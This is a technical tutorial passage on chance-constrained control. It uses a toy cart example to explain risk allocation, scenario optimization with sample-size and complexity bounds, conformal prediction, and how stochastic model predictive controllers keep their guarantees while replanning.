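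Checking the position more often makes this worse. If we split every step into ten shorter ones, with proportionally smaller bumps, the sum for the waiting cart rises to about 57%, while the true risk rises only to about 2.3%. A finer time grid can therefore leave a planner without any feasible plan, even though the cart's motion hasn't changed. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (Lew, Bonalli and Pavone, 2023) gives this problem as a reason to avoid Boole's inequality.

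Their own planner treats a whole trajectory as one event. It simulates a number of trajectories, takes the worst moment of each, and limits the CVaR of those worst moments, so it has no separate risks to add up. They tested it on a simulated drone that carries a payload of unknown mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape. The mass stays the same throughout a flight, so a wrong guess about it affects every step. For comparison they used a planner that relies on Boole's inequality and optimizes the risk allocation. The table gives the median results of 30 runs, with 50 simulated trajectories for the sample-based planner:

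| Tolerance | Violations, sample-based | Violations, Boole | Control effort, sample-based | Control effort, Boole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 2.3% | 54.0 | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 3.9% | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 6.0% | 46.0 | 50.7 |

Both planners stayed within the tolerance every time. At tolerances of 10% and above, the sample-based planner used more of the tolerance and needed 9% to 13% less control effort than the planner based on Boole's inequality. At 5%, the planner based on Boole's inequality needed less control effort, perhaps partly because the worst 5% of 50 trajectories is only two or three of them.

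Besides using Boole's inequality, the comparison planner approximates the drone's state by a Gaussian distribution, which adds its own errors. The sample-based planner met the chance constraint but slightly exceeded its CVaR limit at 5%, 10% and 20%. In a second test, with a car and a pedestrian, the differences in control effort were smaller, at 3% to 7%. These results support the claim that adding up separate risks wastes tolerance when errors persist, but they don't show how much of the extra control effort is due to Boole's inequality.

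For Gaussian noise, a planner can also use the correlations without sampling. Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019), in *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, rewrite the correlated errors as combinations of independent ones. They choose a range for each independent error and require the plan to be safe whenever all the errors stay within their ranges. Because the errors are independent, the probability that they all do so is a product, which the planner can compute exactly. The method was less conservative than Boole's inequality in both of their examples. But it can also be more conservative, because the plan has to withstand the worst combination of errors within the ranges. For the cart's fixed plan of 20 steps, the final margin would be larger than 0.74.

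### Choosing the corrections together with the allocation

The cart's margins are so large mainly because its plan is fixed. A plan can also include a correction rule. After each step, the controller measures how far the cart has strayed from its planned position and adds a push that removes a chosen fraction of the error. This fraction is called the feedback gain. With a gain of 1, each push cancels the whole previous error, so only the latest bump remains and the standard deviation stays at 0.1 instead of growing to 0.45. Splitting the 5% equally then gives a margin of 0.28, so the cart can aim at 0.72 rather than −0.26. The remaining errors are also independent from step to step, so Boole's inequality is nearly exact.

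The pushes now depend on the bumps, and with a gain of 1 they vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the motor has a maximum force, it may be unable to deliver the correction that the plan assumes. Ono and colleagues count this as another possible failure and give it a share of the total tolerance. Lowering the gain to 0.5 makes the corrections vary only about half as much, but it raises the cart's margin to 0.32.

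The best gain and the best allocation thus depend on each other. Optimizing both at once is hard because each margin is the product of σ(k), which depends on the gain, and the Gaussian quantile, which depends on the allocation. The problem is convex for a fixed gain, but not when both are variables. Many methods therefore alternate between optimizing the gain and optimizing the allocation. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) does this for a family of controllers that shape the spread of the state as well as its average. Earlier methods in that family kept the allocation constant. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* argues that alternating isn't guaranteed to reach even a local optimum, since each stage holds the other's variables fixed.

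Its own method selects the gain from a list computed in advance instead of a continuous range. Each gain on the list has known standard deviations and a yes-or-no variable that marks whether the planner selects it. The Gaussian quantile still makes the problem non-convex, so the method replaces the quantile with a simpler function that never underestimates the margin. The result is a mixed-integer problem that commercial software can solve. The solver discards groups of gains once it can show that none of them will beat the best plan found so far.

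In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle planned ten steps ahead and chose among 125 gains each time it replanned. The total probability of leaving a permitted region could be at most 15%. In a second version, the same limit covered either leaving the region or hitting an obstacle. Without the obstacle, the fastest of three formulations took 0.31 seconds on average to find a plan, while solving the problem separately for each of the 125 gains took 1.40 seconds. With the obstacle, the times were 0.35 and 224 seconds. The other two formulations took much longer with the obstacle, at 4.9 and 9.2 seconds.

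These times come from one simulated trajectory per version, and they may still be too long for the vehicle. Its model advances in steps of 0.1. If the unit is seconds, even the fastest formulation takes as long as three steps to compute one action. The 15% also doesn't cover the limits on the motors and on the final position, for which the experiment used separate, fixed tolerances of 1% each instead of optimizing them.

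The objective in this experiment includes a penalty on risk, in addition to the cap, so the planner takes a risk only when the gain outweighs the penalty. When the researchers raised the penalty tenfold, the vehicle took a longer path and stayed further from the obstacle.

The allowed failure probability resets to 15% every time the controller replans. The method doesn't guarantee that a feasible plan will still exist at that point, and it doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission.

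## Replacing the distribution with samples

Nearly every margin so far depends on some knowledge of the distribution, such as its variance or range, and treating estimates from past records as exact is risky. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) shows this for a Gaussian disturbance with a known standard deviation and an estimated mean. The sample mean falls below the true mean half the time, and then the margin is too small. More samples reduce the shortfall, but the probability of violating the chance constraint stays at 50%.

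The scenario approach, which goes back to Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, works from the records directly. The engineer collects N scenarios, requires the plan to succeed in all of them, and solves an ordinary optimization problem:

minimize cost(x) subject to g(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Here x is the plan and δᵢ is the i-th scenario. For one push of the cart, a scenario is one recorded bump, and the solution is to aim at 1 minus the largest of them. The cart then crashes only if a new bump is larger than all N recorded ones.

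The cart's crash probability exceeds ε only if none of the recorded bumps was among the largest ε share of all possible bumps. For N independent bumps, the probability of this is (1 − ε)^N. The chance that the cart crashes on more than 5% of runs is therefore 21% with 30 recorded bumps and less than one in a million with 270. The calculation works for any continuous distribution of bumps, Gaussian or not.

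A scenario can also be a whole run of 20 bumps. If the plan must keep the cart short of the wall at every step of every recorded run, the guarantee covers the joint chance constraint without Boole's inequality.

### Why the number of decision variables matters

A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the solution. For a single push, only the largest bump is a support constraint. With two decision variables, we can picture the plan as a point on a sheet of paper. Each scenario rules out one side of a line, and the optimizer moves the point as far down as it can. The point stops at a corner where two lines meet, and removing any other line does not move it. In d dimensions a corner needs d boundaries, and a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints.

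This limits how often the plan can fail. Suppose a plan computed from N scenarios fails in a new one. Adding the new scenario to the problem would then change the solution, so that scenario would be a support constraint of the enlarged problem. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and the new one is no more likely to be among them than any other. The probability of failure is therefore at most d/(N + 1), averaged over the draw of the N scenarios.

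In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, turned this average into a guarantee with a stated confidence. Writing V for the failure probability of the solution, they proved for every convex problem with a unique solution that

P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For d = 1 it is (1 − ε)^N, as for the cart. The bound is exact for problems that always have d support constraints, so no smaller bound can hold for all convex problems.

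One example starts from 1,650 random points in a plane and finds the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. Three variables define the strip: its slope, height and width. With 99.999% confidence, the strip also contains at least 99% of the distribution that produced the points.

To choose a sample size, an engineer sets the right-hand side equal to β and solves for N. Chernoff's inequality gives a simpler rule. It bounds the sum by exp( −(Nε − d)² / (2Nε) ), which is at most β whenever

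N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d )

For a tolerance of 5%, a β of one in a million and ten decision variables, the rule gives 40 × (13.8 + 10), or 953 scenarios. Solving the original sum numerically gives 643. Raising the confidence adds far fewer scenarios than tightening the tolerance. A β of one in a trillion raises the rule's answer only to 1,506, while a tolerance of 0.1%, with β still at one in a million, raises it to 47,632.

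### Leaving out the worst scenarios

A plan that succeeds in every scenario is often too cautious. With 953 recorded bumps, the cart typically has to aim at about 0.68. It then crashes on about 0.1% of runs, although the designer would accept 5%.

The engineer can instead discard the r largest bumps before solving. For this one-variable problem, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact probability that V exceeds ε, which is the sum in the theorem with upper limit r instead of d − 1. With 953 bumps and the same tolerance and confidence as before, the engineer can discard 18. The cart can then aim at about 0.79, and it crashes on 2% of runs on average. If the engineer knew that the bumps were Gaussian, the cart could aim at 0.84.

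With d variables, the average failure probability is at most (r + d)/(N + 1). The reasoning is the same as before, except that a new scenario in which the plan fails may now also be one of the r discarded ones. Calafiore notes that whether the bound holds depends on how the discarded scenarios are chosen. Removing a scenario that is neither discarded nor needed to determine the plan must leave the plan unchanged.

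Guarantees with a stated confidence also exist when scenarios are discarded. *Chance-constrained optimization via randomization* extends the convex theory to solutions found after removing part of the sample. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) studies a scheme that repeatedly solves the problem and removes the scenarios that support the solution. If fewer than d scenarios support it, the scheme removes others by a fixed ordering until d have been removed in that round.

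### Judging the risk after solving

The 2008 theorem uses the largest possible number of support constraints, but a particular solution may have far fewer. Suppose the cart plans 20 pushes and a fixed rule keeps it far from the wall until the last push. The solution then usually depends only on the recorded run with the largest total drift, but the theorem still uses d = 20.

Campi and Garatti's "wait-and-judge" approach of 2018 bases the bound on what the engineer finds after solving. The complexity of a solution is the size of the smallest set of scenarios that would produce the same solution on its own. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, present software that solves scenario problems and computes the resulting bound. For complexity k, the bound is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

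(β/N) Σ C(m, k) t^(m−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k), with the sum over m = k, …, N − 1

With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most ε(k) at the observed complexity. For 953 scenarios and a β of one in a million, the formula gives:

| Complexity of the solution | Bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4.0% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 500 | 62% |

If the engineer knows in advance that a convex problem has ten variables, the 2008 theorem gives a bound of 3.4% for the same data. Waiting to observe the complexity therefore gives a slightly looser bound when the complexity reaches its maximum, and a tighter one when it is much lower.

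Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, tested the idea on a problem with 400 variables and 1,000 scenarios. For a problem of this size, the 2008 theorem can rule out only failure probabilities above about 45%. Each scenario was a point with 400 coordinates, and the solution had to be at least as large as every point in every coordinate. One extreme point can set the limit in many coordinates, which lowers the complexity. They solved the problem 100,000 times for each of two distributions. The overall spread of failure probabilities differed greatly between the two distributions, but for a given complexity, the failure probabilities were concentrated in the same narrow band under both.

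The designer can also let the optimizer choose which scenarios to violate, at a penalty that grows with the size of each violation. Campi and Garatti (2020), in *Scenario optimization with relaxation*, warn that the share of violated scenarios then understates the risk, because optimization pushes the solution up against the remaining limits. The complexity must count both the violated scenarios and those whose limit the solution just touches. If the cart violates 18 of 953 scenarios and touches the limit of one more, the violated share is 1.9%, but the bound for complexity 19 is 5.6%. Fixing the 18 exceptions in advance gave a bound of 5%, so leaving the choice open raises it only slightly. A designer who tries several penalties and keeps the best plan needs all the certificates to hold. With 100 penalties and a β of one in a million each, the chance that any certificate is wrong is at most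 one in 10,000.

Some decisions have to meet several requirements, each with its own data. The designer could bound the probability of failing each requirement separately and add the bounds, using Boole's inequality. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (Garatti, Manieri and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter joint bound by analysing the probabilities together, which rules out some of the worst combinations that separate bounds would allow.

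### Decisions that are not convex

In a non-convex problem, a scenario can affect the decision without directly limiting it. Suppose a delivery van may use a road only if it was passable on every recorded day. The short road was flooded on three of those days, so the van takes the long one. Those three days don't limit the van's use of the long road, but without them in the record, it would take the short one. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) notes that such inactive scenarios can be part of the set that determines a non-convex solution.

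None of the three days is a support constraint, because the other two would still keep the van off the short road. Any one of them is enough to reproduce the decision, so three equally small sets do so, which is called degeneracy. Degeneracy is common in non-convex problems. In convex problems it takes an unusual coincidence, such as an exact duplicate of a support constraint, and the 2018 theory assumed that it never happens.

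A non-convex problem may also have no useful limit on its number of support constraints. *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives a counterexample in which the number is unbounded. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019), which applies the method to scheduling power plants, notes that the 2008 proof uses convexity only to limit this number. The same theorem therefore applies to a non-convex problem if a limit is known and the problem isn't degenerate.

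That proviso is necessary. Garatti and Campi construct a degenerate problem in *Non-convex scenario optimization* (2024) in which two scenarios are always enough to determine the solution. When the sample contains two scenarios, there is a 50% chance that the solution always fails and a 50% chance that it never does. With d = 2, the 2008 formula would give at most a 19% chance that the solution's failure probability exceeds 90%, but the actual chance is 50%.

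The complexity-based bound doesn't have this problem. Garatti and Campi proved that it holds without the non-degeneracy assumption for any decision rule that meets three conditions:

1. The order of the scenarios doesn't matter.
2. Adding scenarios that the decision already handles leaves it unchanged.
3. Adding at least one scenario that it doesn't handle changes it.

Exact optimization over all the scenarios meets these conditions as long as a fixed rule breaks ties, whether or not the problem is convex. An earlier non-convex theory by Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) doesn't need the second and third conditions, but its bounds are much looser.

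In a simulated test, Garatti and Campi solved a non-convex problem 500 times with 400 fresh scenarios each time. The complexity ranged from 1 to 9. With their β of one in 10,000, the formula gives bounds from 3.6% to 7.4% over that range. The actual failure probability was below the bound every time.

Finding the smallest sufficient set can be hard, but a larger sufficient set also gives a valid, though looser, bound. The engineer can find a sufficient set, though not always the smallest, by removing scenarios one at a time, solving again after each removal, and putting back any scenario whose removal changes the decision.

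*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) generalizes this to any method that reduces a data set to a subset. It bounds the probability that one more example would change the subset. The main condition is that if the method doesn't choose a particular subset, adding another example can't make it choose that subset. As N grows, the bound approaches k/N, the share of the data in the chosen subset.

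This works very well for some learning methods. A support vector machine separates two classes of data with a boundary that depends only on the examples closest to it or on the wrong side of it. The machine's bound depends on the number of those examples, even if the machine has infinitely many parameters.

A large neural network is a harder case. If training a network with a million weights were a convex problem, the sample-size rule would require about 40 million scenarios at a tolerance of 5%. The complexity-based bound doesn't depend on the number of weights, but ordinary training breaks its second condition, because an example the network already handles still changes the weights a little. If reproducing the trained network requires nearly all the data, the bound is close to 100%.

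Campi and Garatti cite Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), who get around this by selecting examples. Training starts with a few examples and repeatedly adds one that the network handles badly, until it handles all the rest well. The bound then depends on how many examples training used. If it used 500 out of 953, the table above gives a bound of only 62%, even if the network is much safer. Testing the finished network on fresh cases avoids this problem because those cases weren't used to choose its weights.

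### Certifying a property after the design

Designers often want to know whether a design has a property that the optimization didn't include. They could test for it on new data, but *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) shows how to reuse the original scenarios. The method takes a set of scenarios that determines the design and adds every other scenario in which the design lacks the property. The size of the combined set is the k in the same function ε(k).

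In one example, a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft was designed using 2,000 scenarios for the aircraft's uncertain aerodynamics. The design condition ensures that a cost combining deviations from the target with control effort is at most 12.04. The controller's complexity was 4, so with a β of one in ten million, at most 1.53% of possible aircraft would break this condition. A stricter condition, which ensures a cost of at most 9.63, failed in 71 of the 2,000 scenarios. The combined set had at most 75 members, which gave a bound of 6.94% on how often the stricter condition would fail.

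The bound is about twice the raw failure share of 3.55%, partly because it holds with very high confidence and partly because the same data were used for design and certification. Reusing the data meant that the designers needed no more of it, which can be a major advantage when each scenario is a flight test or a patient record.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the errors of any predictor to set a margin around its predictions. In the most common form, split conformal prediction, the engineer fits the predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on the other, the calibration set. The engineer then chooses a threshold that only a few of those errors exceed. The prediction for a new case is a range, the predicted value plus or minus the threshold.

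Suppose there are 99 calibration errors and the engineer takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. If the new case is like the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the five largest, so the range misses the true value 5% of the time. This holds even for a poor predictor, although its range will be wide.

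The 5% miss rate is an average over calibration sets. Any one set gives a fixed threshold, and there is a 44% chance that this threshold's true miss rate is above 5%. To be highly confident that the miss rate is within a tolerance, the engineer has to choose a larger threshold.

This is the same problem as the cart's. The threshold is the smallest number that is at least as large as all but r of the errors, so finding it is a scenario problem with one variable and r discarded scenarios. In *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) derived the conformal guarantee from scenario theory, and known scenario bounds from conformal prediction with a suitable definition of error.

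Calafiore uses the connection to divide risk among the steps of a prediction. In a simulation, a linear model predicted a slightly nonlinear system four steps ahead. From 120 calibration runs, Calafiore set a separate threshold for each step, with a total tolerance of 22% for leaving the predicted band at any step. By Boole's inequality, both the tolerances and the β values of the four steps add up. A simple planner then chose the largest constant input that kept the band below a limit. The table compares three allocations, averaged over 1,000 calibration sets:

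| Larger share of the tolerance | Confidence | Runs that left the band | Input chosen | Probability of breaking the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later steps | 92.6% | 6.2% | 0.349 | 1.7% |
| Equal shares | 91.0% | 6.1% | 0.333 | 1.2% |
| Earlier steps | 92.6% | 6.3% | 0.237 | 0.25% |

The allocation hardly changed how often runs left the band, but it changed the planner's choice a lot. When most of the tolerance went to the earlier steps, the margin at step 4 was the largest of all 120 errors, and the planner had to choose a much smaller input. The 22% certificate was loose, since only about 6% of runs left the band. Calafiore also tried a single threshold for the largest error over the four steps, which avoids dividing the risk among them. This gave a slightly narrower band, but the designer could no longer adjust the margin at each step.

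The certificate applies to runs like those in the calibration set, with random starting points and inputs. The planner started from a fixed point and chose its input, so the certificate doesn't cover its runs. Calafiore measured the probabilities in the last column in separate simulations.

### When the future does not resemble the sample

None of these guarantees requires a particular distribution, but all of them require future cases to resemble the sample. Scenario theory usually requires the scenarios and the new case to be independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the sampled cases and the new case is equally likely.

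A sample can be much less informative when its records depend on each other. Suppose an engineer logs 953 bumps over ten days, and the wind on each day makes all of that day's bumps the same size. The log then contains only ten independent scenarios. The chance that the cart crashes on more than 5% of future days can be as high as 60%, whereas with 953 independent scenarios it would be far below one in a million. The engineer can fix this by treating each day as one scenario and collecting data on more days.

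A distribution shift can break the guarantee even when the records are independent. For example, a plan that fails in 5% of runs under the logged conditions might always fail on ice, which the log does not include. If 3% of future runs take place on ice, the failure probability rises to almost 8%. Selective records have the same effect, for example if technicians delete the logs of runs that ended in a crash. More data of the same kind would not correct the error.

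The decision can also change the cases that follow. Other drivers may react to a car that leaves smaller gaps, and a new controller may take a system into states that the old one avoided. Calafiore does not analyze dependent time series and leaves closed-loop operation to future research. A controller that replans at every step faces this problem constantly, because its earlier actions partly determine the situations it must plan for.

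## Keeping the guarantee while replanning

Each time a controller replans, it starts from a state that earlier disturbances have changed, and from some states no plan meets the chance constraint.

Suppose the cart's motor can push it back by at most 0.1 per step. The controller limits the crash risk to 5% at each step, so it can aim no further than 0.84. It first aims at 0.7, but a bump of 0.25 leaves the cart at 0.95. The cart hasn't crashed, but at full reverse the controller can only aim at 0.85, where the risk is 6.7%, so the optimization problem has no solution. Bumps this large occur about once in 160 steps. If the controller had aimed at 0.84, any bump larger than 0.1 would have left the problem without a solution, and one bump in six is that large.

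A controller is recursively feasible if having a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Without this property, the engineer must decide separately what the cart does when there is no solution, and the chance constraint doesn't cover those steps.

Imposing the constraint again from every position can also be needlessly strict. Hewing (2020), in *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, gives the example of a system, similar to the cart, that must stay below a limit at least 84% of the time. The controller that is optimal without the constraint already achieves this. A controller that must meet the 84% requirement from each new position has to act more forcefully whenever the system strays too far, because it must bring the risk back down within one step. It kept the system below the limit 94% of the time, but performed worse on the control objective.

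### Bounding the disturbances

If no bump can exceed a known size, the controller can prepare for every position the cart might reach. Suppose the largest bump is 0.3 and the cart has a stronger motor that can push it back by 0.3. If each push cancels the previous error, the cart always stays within 0.3 of its planned position. Engineers call this band around the plan a tube. As long as the planned positions stay at or below 0.7, the cart never crosses the wall.

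Recursive feasibility then follows from a standard argument. At the next step, the controller can drop the first action of the old plan, keep the rest and add one action at the end. The remaining actions still satisfy their limits because the tube allowed for whatever disturbance occurred. The designer ensures that a suitable last action exists by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, a region where a simple fixed rule keeps the system within its limits forever. *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (2025) uses such a set to prove recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction for nonlinear systems with bounded disturbances.

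This only works if the actions are strong enough. With the weaker motor, enough 0.3 bumps in a row would push the cart past the wall from any starting position.

Bounding the disturbances doesn't by itself make a stochastic controller recursively feasible either. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) assumes bounded disturbances but still needs extra constraints, because a plan that works for 95% of the disturbances may leave no permitted plan after the other 5%. Köhler, Geuss and Zeilinger (2023), in *On stochastic MPC formulations with closed-loop guarantees*, analyse a common solution, which they call robust-stochastic MPC. For each future step, it treats only the last disturbance before that step as random and requires the chance constraint to hold from every state the earlier disturbances could have produced.

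If the cart corrects half of its error at each step, the fully robust margin grows to 0.6 in the long run, and the robust-stochastic margin grows to 0.46. A margin based on the distribution of the accumulated error would be 0.19.

### Backup plans, soft limits and restarts

Gaussian bumps can be arbitrarily large, so a controller may instead switch to a backup when it finds no permitted plan. The cart could reverse at full power or finish its previous plan, and a software agent might halt. Hewing warns that controllers with such backups usually lose the closed-loop guarantee, because the analysis leaves out what happens once the backup takes over.

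Soft constraints penalize exceeding a limit instead of forbidding it. If the penalty is high enough, the cart at 0.95 reverses at full power, which still leaves the 6.7% risk. The optimizer always finds a solution, but the penalty doesn't correspond to a particular failure probability.

Another option is to start the new plan from a different state. The controller of Farina and colleagues starts from the measured state if a permitted plan exists from there, and otherwise from the state that its last plan predicted. *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) explains why the closed loop isn't guaranteed to meet the chance constraint, even though every plan met it when the controller made it.

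The cart shows the problem. Suppose the cart makes no corrections, and only its position after two steps matters. Two bumps have a combined standard deviation of 0.14, so the controller aims at 0.77 to keep the risk at 5%. If the first bump pushes the cart back, the controller replans from the measured position. Only one bump remains, so it may aim at 0.84. If the first bump pushes the cart forward, the controller keeps the old plan.

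Each plan had a 5% risk when the controller made it, but the cart crashes on 7.4% of runs. The controller keeps the old plan only on runs that began with an unlucky bump, and on those runs the old plan fails 9.7% of the time. Using the larger two-step margin after a restart lowers the overall crash rate only to 5.4%.

Köhler and Zeilinger prove that the guarantee holds if the margins are also symmetric and the disturbances have a single symmetric peak. For the cart, this raises the margin from 0.23 to 0.28. Their controller can start from any point between the predicted and the measured state. In a simulated inventory problem, its average cost was 82% of that of a simple linear rule, compared with 83% for always starting from the predicted state and 153% for starting from the measured state whenever possible.

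### Indirect feedback

Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*, always start from the prediction. They split the state into two parts:

x(k) = z(k) + e(k)

The nominal state z(k) is where the planned pushes alone would take the cart, and the error e(k) is what the bumps have added. At the start, z(0) = x(0) and e(0) = 0. If the cart corrects half of its error at each step, the push is u(k) = v(k) − 0.5 e(k), where v(k) is the planned part. Substituting this into the cart's equation gives

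z(k+1) = z(k) + v(k)

e(k+1) = 0.5 e(k) + w(k)

The second equation doesn't contain v. Whatever the optimizer plans, the error has the same distribution, so the engineer can compute it before the run. The method then works as follows:

1. For each step k, compute a probabilistic reachable set, which is a set that contains e(k) with probability at least 1 − ε. For the cart at 5%, it consists of all errors up to 0.164 at step 1, 0.184 at step 2 and 0.190 in the long run.
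2. Tighten the limit on the nominal state by the same amounts. The nominal cart may go to 0.836 at step 1, 0.816 at step 2 and 0.810 in the long run.
3. At each step of the run, start the new nominal plan from the nominal state that the last plan predicted, not from the measured position.
4. Choose planned pushes that keep the nominal state within its limits and end in a terminal set. Among these, choose the ones with the lowest expected cost, predicted from the measured position.
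5. Apply the first planned push together with the correction, measure the new position and return to step 3.

Measurements affect the plan only through the cost in step 4, which is why the method is called indirect feedback. If the bumps have left the cart short of its target, the optimizer can move the nominal state forward to compensate, but only within the limits the engineer computed in advance.

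By the first theorem, if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, whatever the disturbances. The proof shifts the old plan by one step, as in the robust case. It needs no bound on the disturbances, because they affect neither the nominal state's starting point nor its limits. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for a random starting state, if a plan exists from the average starting state.

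The second theorem concerns the closed loop. For the cart, it states that

P( x(k) ≤ 1 | x(0) ) ≥ 1 − ε for each k

The nominal state always stays within its tightened limit, so the cart can cross the wall only if the error leaves its reachable set. The optimizer reacts to past bumps, so the nominal state and the error are generally not independent, but the guarantee holds even so.

Both theorems assume that the dynamics are linear and known, that disturbances add to the state, and that the correction rule is fixed. If the effect of a push depended on the cart's position, the error would depend on the plan, and the engineer could no longer compute its distribution in advance. The engineer must also know at least the mean and covariance of the disturbances. The disturbances may be unbounded and correlated over time. Hewing and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated four-room building where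 the outside temperature in one hour affects the temperature in the next. With unbounded disturbances, limits on the actions must also be chance constraints.

The second theorem limits the risk at each step separately. Limiting the risk over the whole run requires Boole's inequality or a reachable set for the entire path of the error.

*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) extends both theorems to all disturbance distributions whose mean and covariance lie within a given distance of the assumed values. It adds a term to the Cantelli margin, proportional to that distance and to 1/√ε. If the cart's estimates are off by up to 0.01, the extra margin is 0.09 at a tolerance of 5% and 0.63 at 0.1%. Unlike the original, the extended method requires disturbances at different steps to be independent.

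### What the limits miss

Because the limits don't react to measurements, the controller can keep relying on a wrong model even when the measurements don't match it. Hewing and colleagues tested this on a simulated system with a position and a velocity, where the velocity was allowed to exceed its limit with up to 20% probability at each step. With the correct model, the highest violation rate at any step was 8.0% for indirect feedback and 6.9% for a controller that restarted from the measured state whenever it could.

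They then cut the effect of every action to a fifth while the controllers kept using the old model. The violation rates rose to 19.8% and 11.0%. Indirect feedback stayed just within the tolerance, but no theorem guaranteed this.

The researchers fixed most of this problem by adding a soft constraint, which penalizes predicted states outside the tightened limits, with predictions now starting from the measured state. The violation rate fell to 11.3%, and the average cost was 117, compared with 146 for the restarting controller and 91 for indirect feedback without the penalty. Since the penalty changes only the cost, both theorems still hold when the model is correct.

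### The remaining safety of a mission

*Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) imposes a joint chance constraint on the entire mission. Suppose a mission starts with a 95% chance of success. Halfway through, some runs have failed, some are likely to fail, and others are almost certain to succeed. The average chance of success over all runs is still 95%, counting failed runs as zero. An unlucky run can therefore have a much lower chance without contradicting the original figure.

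Wang and Gros turn this into a rule for replanning. At each step, the controller computes the probability that the old plan, with its corrections, would complete the rest of the mission safely from the current state. The new plan must have at least γ(k) times this probability, where γ(k) is a number the designer chooses, at most 1. If the first plan had a success probability of at least S(0), then for a mission of N steps

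P( no failure during the mission ) ≥ S(0) × γ(1) × … × γ(N−1)

A permitted plan always exists because the old plan satisfies the rule. This argument requires the model to be correct and every plan to extend to the end of the mission, but it doesn't require linear dynamics or bounded disturbances.

In practice the controller has to estimate the old plan's remaining safety by simulation. Wang and Gros tested a linear example with 11 steps, S(0) = 98% and every γ(k) = 0.99, which guarantees a success probability of 88.6%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. They attribute the gap to the conservative scenario method they used to compute the plans.

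A mission without an end is harder because failure becomes certain in the long run if the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive level. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* shows that a joint limit over unlimited time is still possible with unbounded disturbances if the probability of a first violation falls quickly enough over time. This can happen when the disturbances shrink as the system settles.

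### One bad bump under each guarantee

Return to the cart that aimed at 0.7 and landed at 0.95. Suppose its mission lasts two steps and the original plan was to move the nominal state to 0.7 and then 0.81, correcting half of the error. This plan had a crash risk of at most 4.6%. The table shows how close to the wall each guarantee now lets the controller aim:

| Guarantee | Furthest permitted aim | Crash risk at the next step |
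|---|---|---|
| At most 5% from the current position | No permitted plan | – |
| The same, with the limit relaxed as little as possible | 0.85 | 6.7% |
| At most 5% as seen from the start (indirect feedback) | 0.94 | 28% |
| At least as safe as the old plan (mission-wide, γ = 1) | 0.94 | 26% |
| No crash for any bump up to 0.3 (robust, stronger motor) | 0.70 | 0% if the bound holds |

Indirect feedback permits a 28% risk because the original 5% already accounted for the possibility of this bad bump. If the first bump had been −0.25, the controller could have aimed no further than 0.69, with a risk of 0.1%. Averaged over all possible first bumps, the risk at step 2 is at most 5%. The controller may choose a safer push, for example if its cost function penalizes overshooting a target.

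Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, reject this kind of guarantee, arguing that a low probability of a puncture, calculated before a trip, doesn't help a driver whose tire is already flat. They also find the schemes inconsistent, because a controller that plans from a predicted state must still find a permitted plan from the real state at the start. It would refuse to start at 0.95 but would continue if it reached 0.95 later.

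Their controller always plans from the measured state. When no permitted plan exists, it relaxes the limits, with a penalty that keeps the relaxation small. For the cart, this means planning as if the wall were at 1.015. They prove that, under certain conditions, the expected need for relaxation disappears over time. While the limits are relaxed, however, the chance constraint applies only to the imagined wall.

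The second theorem of indirect feedback is still correct, because it doesn't guarantee a 5% risk after every possible bump. An owner who runs a thousand carts may care mainly about the share that crash, while someone standing behind the wall cares about the cart at 0.95. Indirect feedback with a soft constraint can address both concerns, since it keeps the guarantee from the start of the run and, with a high enough penalty, would also reverse the cart at full power.

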